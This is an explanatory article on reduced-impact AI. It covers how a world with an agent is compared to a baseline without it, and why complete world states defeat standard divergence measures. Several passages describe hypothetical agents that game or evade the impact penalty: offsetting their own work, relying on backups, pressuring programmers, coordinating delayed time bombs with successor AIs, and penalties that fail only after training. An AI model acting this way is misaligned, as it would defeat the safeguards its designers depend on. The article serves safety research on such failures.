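# Comparing the world with and without an AI agent by coarse-graining world states

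## What it means to compare the world with and without an AI system

Reduced impact, often called "low impact", is the aim that an AI system should do its task while leaving the rest of the world roughly as it would otherwise have been. The idea is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Proposals for reducing impact compare the world in which the system runs with the world in which it does not, and lower the system's score the more the two differ. Most of the difficulty lies in the comparison, because any action changes something, if only the positions of some air molecules, and a full description of a world includes whether the system ran. Researchers therefore group worlds by chosen features and compare the groups, a step they call coarse-graining.

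### Simple goals and powerful systems

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts from three ordinary requests: make paperclips, filter the spam in an email account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system will probably carry these out roughly as the person meant, for example by improving a production line or sorting messages, because it cannot do much else. A very powerful system has more options, and the wording of the request does not exclude the bad ones. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. The paperclip goal is arguably the worst, since read literally it has no stopping point, and taking control of the Earth's resources yields more paperclips than running a factory.

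Listing prohibited harms in an AI's goal gets harder as the system becomes more capable, because each new ability brings harms that nobody had reason to mention before. A designer might first forbid the system to kill people or inadvertently cause their deaths, and later have to forbid it to imprison them or reduce their happiness or liberty. In *Low impact*, an article for the online reference site Arbital, the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky adds that deciding which parts of the world matter is itself a complicated question about human values, and that a list of prohibitions fails if even one item is missing. In his example, an AI asked to paint all cars pink could use self-replicating nanomachines that do the painting and then go on replicating. A designer who had never thought of nanomachines could not have forbidden them, but a penalty on large changes in general would still count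 against them.

A more basic reason to favour small changes is that people have spent a long time arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random large change is more likely to be very bad than very good, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out. If the present state of the world were no better than a random one, there would be little case for preserving it.

A recent theorem strengthens the worry about lists. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent produces a catastrophe if its objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. To specify a safe objective of this kind, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from competence.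 They propose limiting the agent's capabilities and do not analyse an impact penalty. It is unclear whether a penalty that compares probabilities in two situations scores only outcomes, so the theorem does not settle whether reduced impact would avoid the problem.

How much an agent changed the world and whether it made the world better are different questions, but both can use the same reference point. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), uses the value of the world "if no agent is deployed" as the line between beneficial and detrimental performance. Its toy example is a 48-by-48 grid in which human activity has already moved things towards a desirable square and continues to do so. The no-agent future there is worth about 7.8, compared with 0 for a future unrelated to human preferences. The example assumes that human activity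 is helpful, so the gap illustrates the point but does not prove it. Calculating these figures requires the designer's values, whereas a reduced-impact penalty uses the no-agent world only to measure the size of a change. An unrequested cure for a common disease would therefore score very well on value and badly on impact. Designers who use a reduced-impact penalty accept the loss of such benefits so that they don't have to say in advance which changes are bad.

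### Worlds, probabilities and utilities

The formal version of the proposal needs a few terms from probability theory and decision theory.

A *world state*, or "world" for short, is a complete description of a possible world, down to the contents of every inbox and the temperature of the processor the agent runs on.

Nobody knows which possible world is the actual one, so the agent works with a *probability distribution* over worlds. This gives each world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. If there were only three possible worlds, the distribution might give 0.7 to a dry day tomorrow, 0.29 to ordinary rain and 0.01 to rain with a flood. The probability of a statement such as "it rains tomorrow" is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, here 0.29 + 0.01 = 0.3.

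*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another is true. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

In the weather example, the probability of a flood given rain is 0.01 / 0.3, or about 0.033. The formula is undefined when P(B) is zero. This is one reason the proposal lets a chance event, the switch event, decide whether the agent runs. X means that the agent runs, and not-X means that it does not. The proposal then compares the distribution over worlds given X with the distribution given not-X. If a power cut in the nearest town has probability 0.020 given not-X and 0.021 given X, the agent has almost no effect on power cuts. If the probability given X is instead 0.6, the agent has a large effect.

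A *utility function* gives each world a number, higher for worlds that the agent should prefer. For instance, it could give 1 to worlds where an inbox is free of spam on Friday and 0 to all others. Since the agent is uncertain about the results of its plans, it ranks them by *expected utility*, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. A plan with a 90% chance of leaving the inbox free of spam on Friday has an expected utility of 0.9.

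### The general form: task minus penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the agent's whole objective as

U = u − μR.

Here u is an ordinary utility function for the task, such as the spam function above. The penalty R measures the agent's impact and should be close to zero when the world with the agent resembles the world without it. The constant μ sets how heavily a unit of impact counts against success at the task, and U is the total that the agent tries to maximize. The formula is simple because it leaves R, the hard part, undefined.

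The function u has to be bounded, meaning that it cannot rise above some fixed maximum. If every paperclip added one unit to u without limit, a large enough number of paperclips would outweigh any finite penalty for seizing the world's steel. Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) therefore uses a utility that rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. A commenter on the post pointed out that if the agent can always do nothing, and doing nothing earns no utility and incurs no penalty, then U is zero for that option. The agent will therefore reject any plan whose expected penalty μR exceeds the cap on u, because that plan scores below zero.

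Armstrong and Levinstein also want the agent to be able to get close to the maximum easily. With a cap of a trillion paperclips, a modest plan would achieve only a tiny part of the available utility, so the agent would still have a strong reason to be ambitious. Even a low cap leaves some incentive for excess. An agent that has made its thousand paperclips may still be slightly unsure of the count, and the 2012 post describes a hypothetical runaway system that fills the universe with better and better ways of counting them. The cap makes the gain from such behaviour very small, so the penalty has only that small gain to outweigh.

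Armstrong's February 2013 follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, uses the simplest possible case, in which u is 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. The available plans then fall into roughly three kinds. The figures below are invented for illustration, with μ set to 1.

| Plan | Expected u | R | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build a paperclip or two and little else | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
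| Optimise the universe for paperclips | 0.999999 | 50 | about −49 |

The middle plan wins, as it should. But the post says only that R for the last plan is "hopefully very high", and the central problem is to define R so that this is true. The middle plan may also lose to doing nothing if the agent can foresee more of the consequences of building a paperclip than its designers expected, because that raises the plan's R. Armstrong considered this a safety feature, but granted that a system that always does nothing is a failure. Setting μ so that the agent does something useful is a separate difficulty.

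The general form does not cap the penalty R. If it did, an agent that had reached the cap could cause any amount of further change without increasing its penalty. Arbital describes the extreme case, in which every available action incurs the maximum penalty, so the penalty has no influence on which action the agent chooses.

An unlimited penalty is also hazardous. Yudkowsky recalls a penalty proposed on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing minuscule probabilities of gigantic penalties. Yudkowsky concludes that the penalty for a scenario must not grow faster than the scenario's probability shrinks. The particular measures also do not always match the general form. One of Armstrong and Levinstein's candidates for R is the largest gap between two probabilities, which can never exceed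 1. With that measure, the greatest possible impact can outweigh the task only if μ is larger than the cap on u.

### Where the proposal came from

Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the 2012 post with help from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and asked readers for mathematical tools that might make it rigorous. The post started from the observation that when a world contains a very powerful AI system, the most important fact about its future is what the system is trying to do. Armstrong reasoned that if a system has reduced impact, an observer should learn little about the future from knowing its goal, and a world in which it never existed should look much the same. The post already contained the bounded utility, the penalty, the chance event and a first version of coarse-graining.

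The 2013 follow-up took its title from "domesticity", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for the same aim. It tested the idea on a deliberately unrealistic case, in which an AI builds a paperclip inside a box and an antimatter bomb then destroys the contents. It put off the question of how to get useful work out of such a system until the basic definition held up. Armstrong's paper with Benjamin Levinstein, of the same institute, is dated 2015, but many later works cite it as 2017, the year it was posted publicly. In his 2017 notice *Paper on reduced impact ideas*, Armstrong describes it as a write-up of the ideas so far.

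Later assessments have been sympathetic to the aim and cool about the progress. Arbital's verdict on Armstrong's suggestions was that they "were mostly shot down", though they still beat staring blankly at the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* treated side effects as a research problem in machine learning, and judged that systems with a rich enough model to avoid them in general were a long way off. By 2021 there were experiments to review. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, found the early results promising for some types of side effect, with important challenges remaining that they trace to basic design decisions. ("Impact regularizer" is the machine-learning name for a term like μR.)

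Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break the problem into a baseline to compare against, a measure of impact, and a world model that the agent uses to predict the effects of its actions. They conclude that even defining low impact remains difficult, and that researchers have especially neglected the world model. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) reports that impact measures are still confined to relatively simple settings such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state of its environment. This limitation applies less directly to coarse-graining, because Armstrong and Levinstein ask the agent only to estimate the chosen variables, not to measure them precisely. The method then depends on the quality of those estimates, and so on the world model that Naiff and Goel found neglected.

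### The choices a designer has to make

To turn U = u − μR into an objective that an agent could use, the designer has to make several decisions. The designer must define the agent's absence, since a machine that never started is different from one that starts and then sits idle. Complete worlds with and without the agent never match, so the designer must also choose which variables to group them by and how finely to divide the values of those variables. Finally, the designer needs a formula that reduces two probability distributions over those groups to a single number.

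That number should not swing wildly because the agent's activity has unpredictably altered the weather. It also should not be larger for a slight shift in a planet's orbit than for a death, so the designer has to decide which differences count and by how much. The designer also has to allow the requested result, because curing a patient is an impact too, without rewarding the agent for cancelling or hiding the consequences of its actions. Someone also has to test, in simulations and on working agents, whether a small R goes with a small change in the things people care about.

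## Defining the world in which the agent is absent

To calculate R, an agent must compare its own world with one in which it is absent. Its absence can be defined in many ways, and the choice can change the result greatly. For example, a world in which nobody invented a vaccine is different from one in which the vaccine exists but its delivery van broke down.

### A signal through a noisy wire

Armstrong and Levinstein define the world without the agent through a chance event that could keep the AI from starting. The AI's start signal travels along a wire that runs partly through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI starts if the signal gets through (X) and stays off otherwise (not-X). To get the baseline, they take a prior probability distribution over worlds, which does not yet account for the AI running, and condition it on not-X.

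The chance of a blockage must be above zero, or P(A | not-X) would be undefined, but its size makes no difference. Suppose the gas blocks one signal in a million, and the probability of both a blockage and a power cut in the nearest town is 0.00000002. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.02. If a coin toss decided whether the signal was blocked, the two probabilities would be 0.5 and 0.01, which also give 0.02. The designers can therefore make X almost certain, so that they can almost always use the AI, without changing the baseline.

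*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a predictive system, called Scientist AI, whose users could ask how likely an event is, supposing that the system's answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it at once. If that supposition contradicts the data the system learned from, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. A real chance event, such as a wire that sometimes fails, avoids this problem because the supposition can then come true.

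Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a sealed box so that people cannot see whether it is on. This keeps people's reactions to learning that the AI exists out of the comparison. They do not rely on the box to contain the AI. Lindner and colleagues point out that most later work uses an agent that is present but does nothing as the baseline, and that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being present.

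### A master that writes code for a disciple

In Armstrong's earlier designs, the chance event happens after an AI is already running. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a "master" AI's only action is to write the source code for a second AI, the "disciple", which does the work. The code passes through a wire, where a chance event usually leaves it unchanged (X = 1) but occasionally erases it (X = 0). For each piece of code it might write, the master estimates the probabilities of future worlds given X = 1 and given X = 0, and the penalty grows with the difference between them.

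In the 2013 version, the master sits in the box beside an inactive disciple and has no manipulators. Thirty minutes into the experiment, a random process outputs 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it outputs 1, the code goes into the disciple and starts it, unless the master has left the code empty. If it outputs 0, nothing happens. Half an hour later, the antimatter bomb destroys the contents of the box. Moving from near-certainty to even odds does not change the comparison, for the reason given above.

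Armstrong preferred a future chance event because he distrusted the alternative, having a working AI imagine a universe in which it had never started. The AI would have to set aside the overwhelming evidence that it is running, along with whatever follows from that evidence, and it is not obvious how much that includes. The master avoids this problem because it chooses the code before the random process has produced its number, so both futures are compatible with its evidence. One reader suggested a simpler arrangement, in which a single AI models the world with a resistor in its own place. Armstrong liked the idea but thought that a counterfactual about the past would be much harder to specify.

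The drawback is that the master runs in both futures, so anything it does before the random process fires happens in both and adds nothing to R. Armstrong had to assume that the master could affect the world only through the code. He also acknowledged that the AI would need a good ontology (an inventory of the kinds of thing the world contains) and some way to locate X in it. The 2015 paper drops the master and has the signal start the AI itself, so it has to use a prior distribution instead.

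### What not-X reveals and what X causes

Conditioning on not-X treats it as evidence, and an event can be evidence about things it did not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) illustrates the distinction with two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because Kennedy was certainly shot, and we keep that fact while revising our belief about who fired. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false, because here we change the act and follow the consequences, and as far as anyone knows Oswald acted alone.

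The noisy wire can produce the same split. Suppose, using invented figures, that the agent is 99.9% sure the gas is calm and blocks one signal in a million, and thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is turbulent and blocks one in a hundred. If the agent learns not-X, it should raise the probability of turbulence from 0.1% to about 91%. If turbulent gas tends to go with an unreliable local electricity supply, power cuts will be more likely given not-X than given X, and R will measure a difference that the agent did not cause.

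Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge in a footnote that someone interested in the causal consequences of X, rather than in what X is evidence for, may prefer a counterfactual supposition to a conditional probability. They use conditional probability for simplicity. This simplification is harmless if the agent knows the blocking probability exactly, because it then learns nothing more about the gas from the outcome.

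Chantiel, a contributor to an online alignment forum, doubts that anyone can get that far. Chantiel's example replaces the gas with a half-silvered mirror that a photon either passes through or does not. On some interpretations of quantum physics, hidden variables fix the outcome, so the agent learns something about them by learning the outcome. Even if the outcome is truly random, "the photon passed through" does not specify the laws that govern photons and mirrors, so conditioning on it shifts belief towards universes whose laws make passing through more likely. The designers could write present-day physics into the definition of X, but present-day physics may be slightly wrong. In the worst case, the AI invents a device that is harmless according to the written-in theory but destroys the world according to the correct one, and R stays low. For a well-tested mirror, the shift in belief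 about physical law would be minute, but the danger from a mistaken theory is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the size of that shift.

Researchers now build causal comparisons. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) sets the agent's first action by intervention, lets a fixed policy choose every later action, and subtracts a reference tally of future events from the resulting tally. Positive values mark events that the action makes more likely, and negative values mark events that it makes less likely. Because the method sets the action from outside, the action provides no evidence about its own causes. The method measures the effect of one action by an existing agent, which is narrower than the effect of the agent's existence.

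### Why the most similar world is the wrong one

A designer who prefers the counterfactual question needs a rule for choosing the counterfactual world. The standard philosophical answer is based on similarity to the actual world. David Lewis argues in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when some world with both A and C is more similar to the actual world than any world with A but without C.

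Another philosopher, Kit Fine, had already identified the weak point. He considered the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war, on the assumption that no nuclear war ever actually happens. A world in which Nixon presses the button but the signal fails is almost the same as the actual world, while a world in which he presses it and war follows is enormously different. So if the most similar world determines what would have happened, pressing the button would not have started a war.

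An agent that reasoned this way could approve nearly anything. If it asked what would happen if it released a self-copying program, the world most like the undisturbed one would be a world where a disk fault stopped the first copy. The same error occurs when imagining a world without the agent. If an agent has seized the world's steel, the agent-free world most like the actual one is a world where somebody else seized it, so the agent appears to have changed very little.

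Lewis replied by comparing candidate worlds, assuming that the laws of nature are deterministic. In the first, history matches the actual world until just before Nixon presses the button, when a tiny violation of natural law makes a few extra neurons fire in his brain. The laws hold from then on, and the war follows. The second world contains no violation, so under deterministic laws it must differ from the actual world throughout the past. The third has the first world's violation and another small one that stops the signal on its way to the rockets. There is no war, but Nixon's fingerprints are on the button and his gin bottle is emptier. In the fourth, a large and varied violation removes every such trace. Lewis wants the first world to count as closest, so he ranks the standards of similarity to produce that result. Avoiding large violations of law comes first, then maximizing the region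 of exact match, then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance counts for little or nothing, "even in matters that concern us greatly".

That last item matters for coarse-graining, which relies on approximate resemblance. The variables that go into R seem to measure how similar two worlds are, but if they were also used to pick the baseline, R would be as small as it could be, whatever the agent did. Lewis distinguishes the similarity that selects the world to look at from the similarity that makes people say the world would have been "very different" after the button was pressed.

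The noisy wire selects something close to Lewis's first world without a miracle. History is shared until the signal reaches the gas, when a small local event happens, and everything afterwards follows ordinary laws. (The match is imperfect because conditioning also revises beliefs about the past, as it did with the turbulent gas. Lewis calls such reasoning "back-tracking" and excludes it from his standard reading.) The wire also avoids a puzzle that Lewis admitted he could not settle. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. Most people would agree that a bet on heads would have won, which means holding the toss fixed even though it came after the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among several counterexamples to Lewis's ranking, along with a formal argument that different respects of similarity cannot be combined into one without problems.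 A designer who compares probability distributions does not have to say how the coin would have landed, because the chance of heads is 50% given X and 50% given not-X, and the two cancel.

### Starting state, never acting, and not acting from now on

Most later researchers dropped the chance event. They worked in small simulated worlds where the agent moves in steps and has a "no-op", an action that does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested three baselines in such worlds.

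The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent arrived. Every later change then counts against the agent, whoever made it. In one test world, a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. Under two of the three penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt because eating it would be irreversible. It did not do so under the third only because that penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

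The second baseline is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the task is also unfinished in that world, which gives the agent a reason to undo its own work, a problem known as offsetting. Naiff and Goel observe that undoing the work can do more harm the longer the agent waits, because people will have made decisions that depend on it.

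The third definition starts at each step from the state just before it and supposes that the agent did nothing instead of taking its latest action. Each change counts once, when it happens. This causes a problem when the agent is driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing means letting go of the wheel, so at any moment the default outcome is a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. By the same reasoning, it could scrape a row of parked cars without penalty.

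This baseline also misses delayed effects unless the designer adds a way to catch them. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the default includes its breaking. The usual remedy is to simulate both branches into the future with the agent inactive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this remedy is incomplete. In their example, the agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. They therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the agent was inactive from the beginning. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) nevertheless adopts the stepwise version because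 it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say that it should be a safe policy, and that finding one for tasks like driving is an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) treat it as what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, so they don't count harm that would have happened anyway as the agent's side effect. The second view suits R better, because R is meant to measure change. But it gives a useless baseline on the winding road, where inaction is disastrous only because the agent is already driving. The switch event avoids this problem if the signal passes through the gas before the journey begins, because a person is then driving under not-X. It doesn't avoid the problem if the gas sits in the line that hands over control on a motorway, since not-X then leaves nobody driving.

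Some designers replace inaction with a specified substitute. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks that working agents take, pairs each action with a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or logging a proposed change instead of deleting a database table. The contract fixes the pairs in advance so that the operator cannot later pick the default that makes the gap look smallest. Marklund and colleagues describe Kosoy's 2021 proposal, in which the baseline agent always hands the decision to a human. This would handle the steering wheel case, provided the human is ready to take over. These substitutes suit an agent with a known list of actions. Comparing the agent with them measures how far it departs from an approved alternative, but not the effects of having deployed it.

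### After the signal fails

The never-switched-on baseline has its own problem. When the gas blocks the signal, a machine that the designers have spent years on fails to start. In *Humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong considers two reactions. People may conclude that their models of the world are badly wrong, because something very unlikely has just happened, and behave erratically. Or they may feel embarrassed and turn the AI on anyway.

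The second reaction nearly eliminates the baseline. Let d be the probability that the AI causes some disaster if it runs, and r the probability that people restart an identical AI after a failed start. If nothing else could cause the disaster, its probability is d given X and rd given not-X, so the measured gap is (1 − r)d. If the AI is certain to cause the disaster and its designers are 99% likely to try again, the gap is 0.01.

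Armstrong's remedy is to add a second obstacle on the wire. The signal first meets an event Y, which lets it through 99% of the time, and then X, which lets it through with probability 1 − ε, where ε is tiny. The AI uses only not-X as its baseline. People see that the signal has failed but cannot tell where. Given a failure, the probability that Y was responsible is about 1 − 100ε, or 99.99% if ε is one in a million, so people in the not-X world will behave as if Y had blocked the signal. The trick has to fool only the people, not the AI. It deals well with the first reaction, because a one-in-a-hundred failure does not overturn anyone's view of the world. Such a failure is also likely enough that the designers will plan for it, perhaps by promising not to retry at once. But preventing the second reaction depends on their keeping that promise with an expensive and apparently working machine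 in front of them.

A backup system creates the same gap in the measurement without any human decision, a problem Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing. If two AIs share a task and each will do all of it when the other fails to act, each calculates that its partner would produce almost the same result without it. Each therefore scores its own impact as close to zero, although their combined impact is very large. An agent could create this situation for itself by building a backup during one task and relying on it during the next. Measuring the agent's impact across tasks would discourage this, but it would also give the agent a reason to influence its programmers to assign it lower-impact tasks.

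Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. If an AI calculates the penalty R as though its partner were off, it can no longer rely on the partner to make up for its absence, so the penalty includes its full effect. They call this a patch for one issue, and warn that people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.

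Chantiel's other objection combines the retry with the backup. Suppose that whenever one reduced-impact AI fails to start, people start a slightly different one with the same kind of penalty, and that every such AI would destroy the world if it ran. Then the world ends under both X and not-X, and each AI matches its baseline if one destroyed world looks much like another. Chantiel thinks that falling back on a different safety method does not help, because if that method works, nobody needed the reduced-impact AI, and if it fails, the baseline is a ruined world for the AI to imitate. This dilemma omits the possibility that people build nothing further, a commitment that Armstrong's two-stage wire is meant to make easier.

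One reader replied that a delay before the replacement might be enough, since the world would then go without an AI for a while and the two cases would differ. Chantiel gave a time bomb as a counterexample. If the first AI knows that a similar one will start three months after a failure, both can adopt the policy of building a bomb that goes off four months after the first was due to start. The explosion then happens on the same day in either case. A longer delay only changes the date set on the bomb, as long as the comparison covers the period after the replacement starts. If the comparison ends earlier, the explosion falls outside it and adds no penalty.

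The argument does not show that reduced-impact AIs would choose destruction, because making a few paperclips and stopping matches the baseline equally well and receives the same penalty. The choice then depends on the task utility u, under which an AI may still gain a little from excess. Chantiel's scenario also requires each AI to expect its successors to follow the same policy and to count the resulting match in its own favor, which Armstrong and Levinstein's indifference is designed to prevent. However, indifference works only for the systems it covers, and a promise not to build a replacement binds only the people who make it. If another developer would start a similar AI within the year, the not-X world also includes that AI.

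## Why complete world states cannot be compared directly

The noisy wire gives the designer two probability distributions over worlds, one given X and one given not-X. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considered computing R by adding up the gaps between each world's two probabilities, but rejected this because "direct comparisons fail". His reason also rules out most standard formulas for comparing distributions.

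### No world is possible both with and without the agent

A world is a complete description, so it specifies every fact, including whether the agent ran. If the agent runs in a world w, then w cannot occur when the gas blocks the signal, so P(w | not-X) = 0. If the agent does not run in w, then P(w | X) = 0. Therefore, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, one of the two probabilities is zero for every world. This is true whatever the agent does, whether it adds two numbers and switches itself off or seizes the world's steel.

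Deleting only the fact "the agent ran" from the description hardly helps, because any remaining record of the run conveys the same information. The computer's log still has an entry with a start time, and the electricity meter has still moved. Such records may be slightly unreliable, since a fault could write a false log entry. Armstrong's 2012 wording, that one of the probabilities is "(very close to) zero", allows for this.

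Waiting for records of the agent's actions to disappear may not work either. Even if someone erases them, the particles that the agent displaced are still in different places. Armstrong and Levinstein consider comparing only a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. They concede that an observer with unlimited computing power and access to the whole slice might always detect the AI, however little it had tried to change the world.

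### A market with four complete worlds

In a simplified example, a world has only two features, whether the agent ran and whether a market rises, so there are four complete worlds. Without the agent, the market rises with probability 0.50. A harmless agent raises this to 0.52, and a manipulative one to 0.99.

| Complete world | Given not-X | Given X, harmless agent | Given X, manipulative agent |
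|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran, market rises | 0 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Agent ran, market does not rise | 0 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Agent did not run, market rises | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent did not run, market does not rise | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possible outcome. For the harmless agent it is

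½ (0.52 + 0.48 + 0.50 + 0.50) = 1,

and for the manipulative agent it is

½ (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.50 + 0.50) = 1.

The result has to be 1. In every row, one of the two probabilities is zero, so the difference equals the other probability. Each distribution adds up to 1, so the differences add up to 2, which the formula halves. An agent that left the market at exactly 0.50 would also score 1. The formula doesn't compare the two rows in which the market rises, because they differ in whether the agent ran. Most people would ignore that difference and compare them, so they would call 0.52 close to 0.50.

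A small overlap barely changes the distance. If the first feature is instead a log that records every run, but also records a run in one of every million cases where none happened, the distance falls from 1 to 0.999999 for both agents.

### Other standard measures

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome, and averages it using the first distribution's probabilities. For the harmless agent, the first row contributes 0.52 × log(0.52/0), which is infinite. This row alone makes the divergence infinite, as it is whenever the second distribution rules out something that the first allows (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). If the two distributions are swapped, the bottom two rows make it infinite instead. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected this measure for that reason, and left open whether a bounded one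 would do better.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is bounded. It averages the two distributions to form a mixture, then averages their Kullback-Leibler divergences from that mixture. For the harmless agent, the mixture gives the four worlds probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Each world is twice as probable in the distribution that allows it as in the mixture, so every logarithm is log 2, or 1 bit. The manipulative agent's mixture is 0.495, 0.005, 0.25 and 0.25, and the ratios are again 2. Both agents therefore score 1 bit, the highest possible value. This is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds, here whether the agent ran, which a complete world always reveals.

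Machine-learning researchers met the same problem with image generators. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that if the real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that barely meet, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions, however close together the surfaces are. Arjovsky and Bottou also froze a generator after 1, 10 and 25 passes through the training data and trained a new discriminator against it each time. After 25 passes the images were very good, yet the discriminator's error still fell quickly to zero. The low error showed that the two kinds of image could be told apart, but not how much worse the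 generated ones were. Complete world states are trivial for a discriminator to tell apart, because it only has to check whether the agent ran.

Other formulas of this type are unlikely to help. *Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (Butucea, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) studies the *f-divergences*, a family of measures that score two distributions by applying a convex function f to the ratio of their probabilities. The family includes all three measures above and several other common ones. Every f-divergence reaches its maximum when the distributions share no outcomes, and that maximum depends only on f, so whichever one we chose would give every agent the same score.

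Some measures outside the family do vary, such as the bounded Bregman divergences that Armstrong and Levinstein suggest. A simple example is the sum of squared differences, which is about 1.00 for the harmless agent and 1.48 for the manipulative one. When no world is possible in both cases, however, this sum equals the squares of one distribution's probabilities plus the squares of the other's, so it reflects only how concentrated each distribution is. If the market had been 99% likely to fall and an agent made it 99% likely to rise, that agent would score the same as one that left the market alone.

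The same example counts against Armstrong's 2012 proposal to compare only the shapes of the two distributions, such as their variance or number of peaks, while ignoring which probability belongs to which world. The idea was that a powerful AI pursuing its goal would make the future unusually predictable. Armstrong and Levinstein accepted that an AI might thoroughly optimise the world and still produce a distribution of the right shape, but they hoped that a rich enough statistical description would prevent this.

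Armstrong also considered measuring how much extra information it takes to describe the future with the AI, given a description of the future without it. The shortest description might be the AI's source code plus the statement that the signal got through, which could be as short for a dangerous AI as for a harmless one. To fix this, he suggested requiring much shorter descriptions, possibly by discarding some detail, which is a step towards coarse-graining.

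### A penalty that no longer affects the choice

When R equals 1 for every policy, the penalty in the objective U = u − μR does not make the agent safer. Suppose u is 1 if the market rises and 0 otherwise. The harmless policy then has an expected score of 0.52 − μ and the manipulative one 0.99 − μ, so the manipulative policy is ahead by 0.47 whatever the value of μ. Even an agent that starts up and then does nothing scores 0.50 − μ, because running is enough to make R equal 1. Raising μ lowers every score equally, so it does not make the agent more cautious. If R is the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, every policy scores minus infinity and the agent cannot rank them.

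The result is slightly different if the baseline is an agent that is present but idle, because idleness then carries no penalty. Every other policy leaves some trace of activity and still has R = 1, so they all incur the same penalty, μ. Before the penalty, the harmless policy gains 0.02 over doing nothing and the manipulative one gains 0.49. The agent therefore manipulates the market if μ is below 0.49 and does nothing if μ is above 0.49. No value of μ makes it choose the harmless policy. Armstrong and Levinstein worried that designers who gradually lowered μ might go straight from an agent that does nothing to a dangerous one, which is what would happen in this example.

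Penalties can max out for other reasons, as one did in the sushi-belt experiment. Naiff and Goel describe how this can happen with a measure called unreachability, which is 1 minus a score for how easily the agent can get back to the baseline state. Once the agent can't get back, the score is zero and the penalty is 1, so breaking a vase gets the same penalty as burning down the house. Relative reachability fixes this within the same framework by averaging over all states how much harder each has become to reach, so the penalty grows as the agent closes off more of them. The problem with comparing complete worlds lies in the descriptions being compared, and Butucea and colleagues' result means that no other f-divergence will fix it.

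### Safe in training, unsafe later

A penalty that was maxed out from the start would be easy to catch. Yudkowsky's *AI Alignment* (2016), a talk at Stanford University, describes a more worrying case, in which the penalty works at first and then stops working as the agent learns more. The agent has to fill a cauldron while changing as little else as possible. It models the world as a network of events joined by arrows from causes to effects, and its penalty is the number of events its action disturbs. With a crude model, pouring one bucket of water disturbs a few events and flooding the workshop disturbs many, so the penalty favours the single bucket.

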